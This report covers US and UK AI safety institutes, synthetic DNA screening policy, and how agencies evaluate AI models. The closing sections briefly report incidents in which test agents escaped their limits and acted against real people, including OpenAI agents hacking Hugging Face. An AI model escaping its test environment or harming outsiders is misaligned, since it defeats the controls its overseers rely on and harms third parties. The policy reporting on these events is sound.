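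For a developer, it may not matter much that the guidance is a draft. The final version would also have been voluntary, and the advice about threat profiles or red teams is as usable now as it was in 2025. A government buyer has more reason to hesitate before writing the document into a contract, since NIST might still change or abandon it. The public also hasn't seen how NIST would respond to the second round of comments, which included the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The draft is also dated, because it was written before anything could be learned from the models of 2025 and 2026.

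### The request about specialized models

The institute had begun to look at specialized models separately. In October 2024 it published *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (NIST, 2024), a request for information, which is a formal way for an agency to seek public advice. According to *NIST seeks comments on safety considerations*, a copy of the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the request covered models that help analyze, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. The institute wanted to know how people develop and use these models responsibly.

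These models are hard to regulate sensibly because their useful and harmful abilities overlap so much. According to the institute, quoted in FedScoop, they can speed up drug discovery and the development of medical countermeasures, but could also help someone design more dangerous pathogens or toxins. The questions also covered the use of two models together. Assessing each model alone might miss their combined effect, for instance if a chatbot made a specialist tool easier for a beginner to operate.

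In a response to NIST that year, CSET warned that a common question set doesn't suit specialized models. The Johns Hopkins center and the Frontier Model Forum (2024), an association of leading AI developers, also responded. The Forum welcomed the request, but its work is on general-purpose AI, so it was not an obvious source of advice about protein design tools.

NIST does not appear to have published a summary of the responses to the request, or separate guidance for specialized models. The institute had said only that the responses "may inform" its approach to biosecurity. The second draft of AI 800-1, which has a chemical and biological appendix, appeared six weeks after the Johns Hopkins center sent its response, so the responses may have influenced it.

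### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The institute observes in AI 800-1 that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk much more than a model does. One such control applies to orders of synthetic DNA or RNA, known together as nucleic acids. Biologists routinely send a sequence to a company, which makes the material and ships it to them. Some laboratories can make it themselves with a benchtop synthesizer.

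To screen an order, a company uses software to compare it with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks who the customer is. In voluntary guidance, the US health department (HHS, 2023) recommended that suppliers verify every customer's identity and investigate any order that the software flags. Most matches have an innocent explanation, such as vaccine research. Screening is attractive as a defense against AI misuse because it works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook.

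Screening synthetic DNA orders depends on suppliers agreeing about what to look for. The first federal guidance, in 2010, focused on sequences from an official list of dangerous agents and toxins. But EBRC's *Enabling Quality, Measurable Synthetic DNA Sequence Screening* says that defining a sequence of concern is a significant challenge. If two companies define it differently, one may fill an order that the other would stop.

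The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a nonprofit, worked on this with NIST under a two-year agreement. HDIAC, a Defense Department information center, reports that NIST made the agreement to carry out a task in the 2023 executive order. NIST also built a set of test sequences and sent it, without the answers, to the developers of screening tools. NIST reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and had an overall accuracy above 97%. When the tools disagreed on a sequence, usually only one differed from the rest, often because its developer had defined "concern" differently.

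Those are good results, but the test covered only baseline screening, the minimum that a tool should manage. It is weaker evidence about sequences that don't resemble anything on a list, including ones designed with AI. A tool with high accuracy can also produce many false alarms. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders, 100 of which contain a sequence of concern. A tool with 96% sensitivity would catch 96 of them and miss four. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless orders, its accuracy would still be 98%, but staff would have about 2,000 false alarms to check, and fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct.

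A shared test set lets NIST compare tools on the same orders and developers see where their tools disagree. Its role in screening is roughly that of a certified reference sample in a food laboratory.

NIST's Material Measurement Laboratory, which covers biology and chemistry, probably runs the screening project, not the AI institute. The institute's news list has no item on screening. Both efforts stem from the 2023 order, and NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* presents the project as a response to the possible misuse of AI. The institute studies what a model can contribute to a harmful plan, while the screening project deals with a later step, when someone tries to get the material.

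### How screening became a condition of research money

Congress hasn't required DNA suppliers to screen, so successive administrations have relied on the government's role as a research funder. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the first attempt, a framework that the White House science office released in April 2024. Under it, laboratories with federal life sciences funding would have to buy from suppliers that screened. Suppliers were to judge their software by NIST's standards "where available", according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), so part of the rule depended on documents that NIST might not yet have written.

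Gene synthesis suppliers vouched for their own compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argued that this had allowed dangerous gaps, and recommended audits and realistic tests by outsiders.

On May 5, 2025, Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed without a new version. More than 400 days after the order, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to the office asking whether one existed. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the path forward in this period as uncertain.

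The White House finally issued a replacement on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describe the main changes. (NTI is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the CITI Program trains researchers in compliance.)

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
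|---|---|---|
| Evidence of compliance | Mainly the supplier's own word | NIST verifies screening services and tests suppliers |
| What suppliers screen | At first, each stretch of 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorized |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

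NIST will write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. HHS, working with the agriculture department, will publish a list of approved suppliers. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

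This gives NIST unusual influence for an agency that mostly publishes voluntary advice. It can't fine a DNA company, but a company that uses an unverified screener will lose its federally funded customers. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework became binding in a similar way.

NIST may not be able to do the work in time. NTI points out that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes the Stanford biologist Drew Endy, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but notes that NIST has a great deal to do quickly and may not get the money.

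The policy also leaves out privately funded laboratories. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that it doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that some ways of modifying DNA don't involve such an order. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who also supports the policy, finds some of the key wording vague and hopes suppliers will decide to screen every customer.

Many suppliers with federally funded customers will probably screen all their customers, since one procedure is simpler than two. But a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI therefore wants Congress to extend the rules to the whole market. The Commerce Department would write them, and NIST would test the screeners, including on AI-designed sequences. Bills in both chambers, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would provide a starting point. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis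 Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter whose signatories include leaders of American DNA manufacturers, which would have to comply, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Manufacturers that already screen also have a commercial motive to support a law, because it would impose the same costs on competitors that don't.

Britain began with voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers, which its science department, DSIT, published in October 2024. The American policy may still affect British companies. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that the economic incentive of access to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. A British supplier that wants to keep selling to federally funded American universities will have to meet the American standard, whatever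 its own government requires.

### How much should the guidance reveal?

NIST AI 800-1 advises developers to "consult relevant experts" when they design a biological test. Nobody could misuse that advice, but a company with no biologists doesn't learn much from it. If NIST instead published a list of the tasks on which a model's help would be most dangerous, it would help the company decide what to test for but also show someone planning an attack what to ask about.

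The U.S. AI Safety Institute recognizes the first half of this problem in its draft, noting that information about biological and chemical weapons may be closely guarded, so a developer may have no access to the expertise it needs. SIIA's request for more technical guidance is hard to satisfy for the same reason.

The institute's compromise is to publish the procedure and restrict some of the details. Developers can release a high-level summary of what a red team achieved, along with a representative part of the test data. They can share the most sensitive material only with national security authorities, who can study it in classified settings. This arrangement suits large American companies that already deal with the government, but it does little for a university group with a new protein model and no government contact. Outside scientists also can't check the material that stays secret.

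Public consultation has a related weakness. NIST warned people commenting on AI 800-1 that it might have to release their submissions under the Freedom of Information Act, so experts who knew where the draft was too vague about biology had a good reason not to give details.

In screening, it is easier to separate what must be public from what can be withheld. The rules must be public because thousands of laboratories have to follow them, but the test sequences and the record of which tool missed which sequence can be withheld. NIST's summary of its test gives the minimum scores for the whole group of tools without ranking them. These scores show that baseline screening works fairly well, though a supplier choosing between tools would want to know more.

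Some advocates want to protect information about the suppliers as well. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out four goals for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio. One is "strategic ambiguity", which means that a bad actor shouldn't be able to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through. The government's public list of approved suppliers will make this harder. Researchers need the list to know where they may buy, but it will also show which companies are not on it. An unlisted company may still screen carefully, so the list won't reliably identify companies with weak screening. The ambiguity would be easier to preserve if every supplier had to screen, because being unlisted would then no longer suggest that a company might not screen.

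## How does the US institute's advice reach federal agencies, and do they use it?

The US institute can't order a department to test a model or to stop using one. Following its advice is voluntary unless the president, the White House budget office or the department itself turns it into a rule or a contract term. The institute's advice to other agencies rarely has backing like that of the 2026 DNA screening policy, which gives NIST's standards force by tying research money to them.

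### Orders and plans from the White House

Agencies can act quickly on a presidential order when it is specific. Three weeks after Trump signed the order on the term "super intelligence", *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported on an internal cable that applied the term to the department's emails, speeches, websites and job titles. The instruction was easy to follow, and anyone can check on the department's website whether staff have followed it.

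The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) gives the institute much more useful work but puts less pressure on anyone else. NIST and the institute are to publish guidelines and resources that help agencies evaluate AI systems "for their distinct missions and operations" and for compliance with existing law. The institute is also to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they have learned about building evaluations. Agencies are not required to read the guidelines or attend the meetings.

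The mission that Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave the institute in 2025 includes coordinating with other federal agencies (House Science Committee, 2026). But his instruction doesn't oblige those agencies, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, to coordinate with the institute.

One recommendation in the plan would require agencies' security chiefs to consult the institute and several other officials about AI "as appropriate", which gives the chiefs a lot of discretion. The White House wanted CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to include this requirement in its playbooks for responding to security incidents.

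*White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, by the law firm McDermott, describes the plan's goals as nonbinding. On the day the plan was released, Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan* that its value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did.

NIST is fairly generous in counting its own progress in its March 2026 slides, which match its publications to the plan's tasks. It lists AI 800-2, the statistics report AI 800-3 and the monitoring report AI 800-4 under the task on guidelines for agencies' own evaluations. Agencies can use these, but they are general documents, and the goal on the same slide is to develop guidelines "for frontier developers". NIST lists a series of public webinars under the task on twice-yearly meetings, but its Information Technology Laboratory runs them, not the institute. More than 1,700 people registered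 for the March webinar, on international standards, but a webinar isn't much help to an official who wants to ask another department how it tested a chatbot.

### The budget office's rules

The rules that agencies must follow come mostly from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Brookings notes that when Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order, he did not address what agencies had already done under it. OMB clarified this on April 3, 2025, with two memos that replaced the previous administration's.

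The first, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI. It required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, and the large departments to publish an AI strategy within 180 days. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as a person's rights, safety or access to government programs. An agency must stop using a high-impact system if it can't properly reduce the system's risks.

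The second memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers purchasing. It requires agencies to test vendors' systems "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. Contracts must let the agency keep checking performance after the purchase. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must use data it has defined. The data should resemble the data in real use, and the vendor shouldn't be able to see it.

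This is close to the advice from the institute and the International Network on choosing relevant tasks and keeping test questions secret. But OMB issued the memo almost ten months before NIST released AI 800-2, and did not mention NIST or the institute in it. A department can therefore test AI much as the institute recommends without having read any of its work.

A third memo, from December 2025, is narrower and has more force. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. At a minimum, they must ask the vendor for four things:

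- the policy on acceptable use;
- a model card or similar document, which often includes benchmark scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask the vendor for the methods and results of its own bias tests. Contracts should make the key requirements a condition of payment, so a vendor who refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

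This memo doesn't mention NIST or the institute either. Hickok (2026), writing for *Lawfare*, criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for demanding too little scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is especially relevant here because the institutes exist partly so that governments don't have to rely on developers' own tests. OMB may see the omission as a division of labor, since both purchasing memos exclude work on general testing methods for the whole government, which is the institute's job. But OMB could easily have added a sentence telling agencies to consult the institute's methods.

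The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) turns the December OMB memo into instructions for the department's contracting officers, the officials who sign contracts on the government's behalf. The department issued the letter on May 8, 2026. It took effect immediately and stays in force until the department withdraws it. Its references include a NIST publication, but that publication is a guide to deciding which computer systems count as national security systems and does not cover AI testing.

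A president's policy on ideological bias took about ten months to get from an executive order, through OMB, to the federal staff who buy software. The institute's methods could reach them the same way if OMB named those methods in a memo. Any department can also write AI 800-2 into a contract on its own.

Agencies have more freedom under the current memos than under Biden's. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this makes it harder to apply the rules consistently, because each agency is now more responsible for building its own oversight system. An agency with a large technical staff may do this well. Agencies without one have the most to gain from a ready-made method but are probably the least likely to adapt a long technical draft to their own needs.

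### The testing task force

Agencies can also learn what the institute knows by working with it. The institute set up the TRAINS task force on November 20, 2024, under the Biden administration. Its members contribute experts and equipment, and they develop tests and assess risks together, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Their subjects include nuclear and radiological security, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories. One of them, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, announced its membership that December (PNNL (2024)).

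The task force continued after the change of president. NIST still listed it as active in March 2026, and on May 4 added a note to the original announcement saying that participants now came from more than ten agencies. The next day, the institute announced new agreements with developers and gave the task force a part in the testing, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. It is unclear how much the task force has grown, because the March slides name only five members besides the institute but count CISA as part of the Department of Homeland Security, and the May figure may count such bodies separately.

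The task force has no power to make its members act on a result. It probably doesn't need much, because a specialist who helped test a model already knows what happened and can explain it to colleagues. The institute may well have the most influence here, though this is also the work outsiders can see least, since it concerns national security and some of it is classified. The OMB memos don't make it more visible, because they don't apply to AI in national security systems.

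In October 2026, the institute also joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA in issuing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing.

### The agreement with the General Services Administration

The institute's best route to ordinary civilian departments is its agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced the agreement on March 18. It is a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what the two bodies intend to do together.

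The agreement concerns USAi, GSA's platform for trying out AI models. FedTech (2025) describes three parts. Employees use a single chatbot to reach leading models from several companies. Programmers can connect the models to an agency's software, for example to process large amounts of data without a person typing each request. Managers use a console to control who uses the models and to evaluate how well the models perform. Typical uses include chat, writing code and summarizing documents, according to MeriTalk.

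USAi has been free for agencies, but CDO Magazine reports that GSA planned to start charging them in fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. GSA has also negotiated government-wide purchasing deals, called OneGov agreements, with AI companies. An agency can therefore try several models on USAi and then buy one on the negotiated terms.

In its announcement of the partnership, GSA says the institute will provide tools and advice on methods for evaluating advanced models. The institute will help GSA choose benchmarks and interpret the scores, and carry out hands-on testing within real federal work. The two will also write evaluation guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use. NIST adds in its announcement that the resources will help agencies assess a system before deploying it and measure its performance afterward.

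MeriTalk reported that the institute would select the benchmarks. GSA described a smaller role for the institute, apparently leaving the choice with GSA. That seems better, because GSA knows more about what agencies buy and is accountable for the platform.

The partnership could save a lot of duplicated work. If 20 agencies want to know whether a model follows instructions hidden in a document, GSA can test that once for all of them. Summarizing asylum claims, tax disputes and safety inspections would still need separate tests, because the mistakes to worry about are different for each. The checklists are meant to help each agency do this testing itself.

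Judging by NIST's website, no checklist has been made public. In early December 2026, almost nine months after the agreement, the site's list of the institute's news included several model evaluations and a draft on uplift from that period, but no guidelines for agencies, checklists or test results from the work on USAi. GSA may have shared some of this material privately. Vought's purchasing memo told GSA to build an online collection of tools for buying AI that only executive branch agencies can open, and no one else could see a checklist posted there.

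In May, seven weeks after the agreement, Stevie Bergman, who leads the institute's applied systems team, said that NIST still needed to work out how to equip people to judge which system to adopt and which is best for their purposes (GovCIO Media, *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, 2026).

### Choosing a model to summarize case files

Suppose a benefits agency hears 50,000 appeals a year and wants a model to summarize each case file for the officer who decides the appeal. It is considering two American models, A and B.

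The agency should first decide which mistakes matter. A summary that omits a late medical report could lead to someone being denied a pension, while an awkward sentence only wastes a few seconds. The agency therefore defines a serious error as omitting or inventing a fact that could change the decision.

The agency also has to decide whether the use is high-impact, which depends on whether the summary is the main basis for officers' decisions. It probably is if they are busy and mostly rely on it, but probably not if they read the whole file anyway. The agency can't be sure which they will do, so the cautious choice is to treat the system as high-impact from the start and tell bidders what documents they will have to provide.

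Next, it needs test files. A public benchmark made of news articles would say little about 60-page appeals with scanned letters and contradictory dates. The agency takes 300 closed cases, and experienced officers list the decisive facts in each before anyone sees a summary. Staff use 50 cases to try out prompts and keep 250 for the final test. (The International Network's rule of thumb would leave only 60 to 90 for the final test, but this agency plans to try just a few prompts and has more need of a precise result.)

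Sending the files to a vendor's ordinary online service would breach their confidentiality and let the vendor see them before the test. Vought suggests that agencies consider a test environment on their own networks, and the contract has to forbid the vendor from using the agency's nonpublic data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The institute is also looking for better solutions. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with data without handing it over, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

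Both models then summarize the same 250 files, and officers check the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose these are the results:

| | Files |
|---|---|
| Serious error by both models | 10 |
| Serious error by A only | 10 |
| Serious error by B only | 25 |
| No serious error by either | 205 |

A made 20 serious errors (8%) and B made 35 (14%). Because both models worked on the same files, the agency can use a paired comparison. Only the 35 files on which the models differ affect the standard error of the 6-point gap, which is

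√(35 − 15²/250) / 250 ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, so A is very likely better at this job.

A is also more expensive. Suppose it costs 40 cents per file and B costs 10 cents. Over a year, A would cost $15,000 more and avoid about 3,000 serious errors, or $5 per error avoided. At the bottom of the interval, it would avoid about 700, at roughly $21 each. Both figures are much less than the cost of rehearing an appeal, so the agency should buy A, whatever the two models' scores on general benchmarks.

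Someone should also read the 20 files that A failed on. If most of them contain handwritten notes, the agency can have people summarize files with handwritten notes and use the model for the rest.

Vought requires contract terms that let the agency monitor performance regularly, and suggests doing so every three or six months. He also encourages agencies to make vendors either meet a performance standard before releasing a new version or go back to the old version if the new one falls short.

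Suppose officers check 100 new summaries each quarter. If the rate of serious errors is still 8%, they should find about eight, but the number will vary by chance. They would find 12 or more about 10% of the time and 14 or more about 3% of the time, so the agency might investigate when a check finds at least 14. If the true error rate doubled to 16%, a single check would find that many about 75% of the time.

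When a model starts making more serious errors on new cases, the agency can run the current version on the original 250 files. If it again makes about 20 serious errors, the model has probably not got worse, and the new cases are probably harder. If it makes 40, the vendor has probably changed something. This test works only if the agency has kept the files secret.

The institute's publications would help with much of this, especially the choice of test, the paired comparison and the reporting, but the compulsory parts all come from OMB. Staff would also still have to read the summaries. If an officer needs 20 minutes to check each one, the 500 summaries in the first test would take 167 hours, or about four weeks of one person's time, not counting the time needed to prepare the files. A small agency will be tempted to leave the testing to the vendor, which OMB allows when that is more appropriate,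 provided the agency supervises the testing closely and, if practicable, can reproduce the results.

### Have agencies changed any decisions?

If the benefits agency's purchase file cited AI 800-2, that would show that someone knew about the document, but someone might have added the citation after the decision was made, to make the file look thorough. If the agency had planned to rely on the vendors' scores and switched to its own test after reading the guidance, that would be better evidence that the agency used it. The institute's advice would have changed the decision only if the agency would otherwise have bought model B.

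There is no public evidence that federal agencies have used the institute's advice. The best review so far is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which compares the plan with the public record up to August 27, 2026. The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations and found that the administration had produced a finished public document or program for seven, partly carried out 54 and was working on nine. It could not verify the other 33. Model evaluation was one of the more successful areas, because the institute had published several reports on named models. But the Wilson Center found that the public record did not yet show how agencies used those findings in purchasing, protecting critical infrastructure or other decisions.

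The Wilson Center suggests that the gap may come from confusion within the AI industry about what benchmarks are good for. That is plausible, but another, simpler explanation is that the institute's recent public reports on named models are about Chinese models, while OMB's policy is to buy American ones. An official choosing between two American models can find scores in those reports only for the American models the institute happened to include, and only on its general tests.

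The same policy makes it hard to tell whether the evaluations have kept Chinese models out of government. OMB told agencies to favor American AI in April 2025, almost six months before the institute's first DeepSeek evaluation. A department that avoids DeepSeek may be following that policy, worrying about where its data would go, or responding to the institute's results. A ban that follows an evaluation shows influence only if the department cites the evaluation or someone involved explains what changed their mind. The institute's influence may become easier to trace, because the White House also asked it to work with national security agencies on the risks of foreign AI in critical infrastructure, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. An agency that restricts a product for security reasons will often have to justify the decision to the companies affected.

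Agencies' AI strategies are limited evidence of whether they use the institute's advice. The large departments' strategies were due by September 30, 2025, four months before NIST released AI 800-2, so a strategy published on time couldn't have drawn on it. It could have drawn on the institute's earlier work, but strategies mostly describe plans, and a department can promise rigorous evaluation without changing its purchasing.

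Other claims about use concern intentions. According to FedScoop, the DualChem benchmark is supposed to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, but Scale AI released it only in October 2026, so it is too early to expect results. The agreement with GSA is stronger evidence of demand, because a large agency with plenty of other advisers sought the institute's help. The growth of the task force suggests that the security agencies also want that help, but neither development shows what agencies did with the advice.

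Secrecy and poor record-keeping could both hide any influence the institute has had. A finding that it passed to the Defense Department might have stopped a purchase without the public hearing of it. Civilian agencies have less reason for secrecy, but they may not have kept records. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, according to the Wilson Center. If GSA doesn't record why agencies chose one model over another on USAi, it won't be able to tell whether the institute's help made a difference.

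## How do institutes in other countries serve their governments?

Evidence that the British government uses its institute's advice is easier to find. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI might advance beyond human control, and read parts of a letter from UK AISI to explain why. The European Union has given its AI Office legal power over developers. The institutes in Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada mostly offer guides, tools and research.

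### A move to the center of British government

Until July 2026, UK AISI belonged to DSIT, the science and technology department. Burnham, the new prime minister, then broke up the department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the job of getting civil servants to use AI.

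The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* cites media reports of an earlier government plan to give UK AISI more independence from ministers. DSIT reportedly wanted a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't direct day to day.

Each arrangement has a drawback. An arm's-length institute could publish an unwelcome result more easily, but might have trouble getting a busy prime minister to read it. The Cabinet Office can get the institute's findings read, but it also wants the civil service to adopt AI quickly, and the institute is the part of government most likely to find reasons to slow adoption.

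Jade Leung was the institute's link to the prime minister until the end of September 2026, serving as both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that she stepped back for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to Burnham's new AI Taskforce. Someone with both jobs can explain a test result to the prime minister directly, but the prime minister's main adviser on AI may then be poorly placed to question the institute's work.

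The AI minister, Narayan (2026), says in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute has more than a hundred technical experts. In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for its testing, research and work on technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give the period the money covers, so it can't be read as an annual budget.

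The same package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits don't go to UK AISI, which tests both companies' models, but they give the government another reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Keeping staff may be harder than finding money. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows that Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, gave evidence to MPs in October 2026 as co-founder of another organization, Resolution. A body with about a hundred experts can replace a departing scientist, but it has to compete for recruits with companies that pay far more.

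### Working with the security agencies

UK AISI measures what models can do, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organizations how to defend themselves. Cybersecurity rules draw on the work of both. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the government would consider whether to strengthen protections against increasingly independent AI systems. It could do so through NCSC guidance, a planned statutory code of practice, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, the NCSC's framework for judging the security of essential services. UK AISI will supply evidence and technical expertise.

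If the institute's findings end up in the statutory code, they will have more force than anything it publishes itself. NIST's voluntary documents become binding in the United States in a similar way, but in Britain the minister has already named the institute as a source of evidence for the rules.

UK AISI is also using NCSC advice to tighten its test environments after a summer 2026 incident in which its test agents acted against real people. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. Narayan told Parliament that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. The incident is embarrassing for an institute that works on AI security, but publishing the investigation probably helped other testers.

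The minister added that the affected organizations had all met their own countries' cybersecurity standards. The standards may therefore need to change, which is a reason to involve UK AISI that outweighs the failure of its own controls.

The institute also works with the wider national security community, Narayan told Parliament in March (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Little of this work is public, for the same reasons as in the United States. When the institute took its present name in February 2025, the government promised to share its research with allies and to test models from any country, whether open or closed, according to *Monday 24th February 2025* (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

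### What a trend tells a minister

A test of one model soon goes out of date, so UK AISI also publishes trends across many models. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. The government publicized that figure in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In May 2026, the institute published a shorter estimated doubling time of five months and said the newest models were well ahead of even that trend.

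The difference is larger than it may look. A task length that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. If it doubles every five months, the factor is 2^(12/5), or about 5.3. Over two years, the first rate multiplies the length by 8 and the second by about 28. A department planning a two-year security program would prepare for quite different attackers depending on which figure it used. (The two estimates may not cover exactly the same tasks, so the change between them is only a rough guide to whether progress has sped up.)

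Ministers use these figures. Narayan gave Parliament the five-month estimate as evidence that the ability to control AI systems must advance along with the systems. A minister can explain a trend in one sentence, which is hard to do with a score on a simulated network. But a trend is also easy to extend too far. Twenty-eight-fold growth assumes that the rate will hold for two years, and UK AISI's estimate changed in much less time.

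### Did the institute's letter change a decision?

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the institute's directors, is dated November 29, the day before Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Committee member Liam Byrne published a transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), in which Burnham reads out parts of the letter. In those passages, the institute said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

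In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for public benefit. He wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact". UK AISI will publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

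The letter can't have caused all of this. Burnham promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, the Treasury announced the institute's extra money in October, and Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on November 28, all before the letter arrived. He told the committee that the institute and conversations with developers and other leaders had prompted his intervention. A separate review of departments' cyber defenses followed an attack on the work and pensions department.

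Still, this is better evidence of influence than anything public about the US institute's advice to civilian agencies, because the head of government named the institute as a source and quoted its reasoning. The advice probably affected what he said and when. It is less clear that it changed what anyone has to do, because Burnham asked developers to be transparent but did not announce a legal duty.

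The episode also shows how advice can lose its caveats. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes to the letter the claim that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says this himself, commenting on the passage he had just read, in which the institute called the extent of the process highly uncertain. The article does report another of the institute's warnings, that nobody has reliable evidence today's limited safety techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems.

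### What MPs want changed

Twelve days before Burnham's appearance, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Byrne, published its own assessment, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praises UK AISI as an internationally recognized center of expertise but points out that it isn't a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that a developer will act if the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than the developer does.

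The committee lists ten gaps in British policy. For example, there is no legal right of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting, and no power to halt a release. The government also hasn't defined how much risk is acceptable. If UK AISI found that a model completed an attack in all 12 attempts, no British rule would determine what should happen next.

In his October speech, Narayan compared the present with the 1830s, when Parliament had laws to protect children in factories but nobody to enforce them, so it created an inspectorate of four people. The comparison is less flattering to the government than he may have intended, because Britain now has the experts but no law on frontier AI for them to enforce.

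Other MPs had raised the same issue earlier. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the minister on September 4 whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face. In a statement three days later, Narayan described the incidents and planned work on cybersecurity rules, but announced no new duties for developers. On September 23, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He went a little further in October, promising to legislate "wherever necessary".

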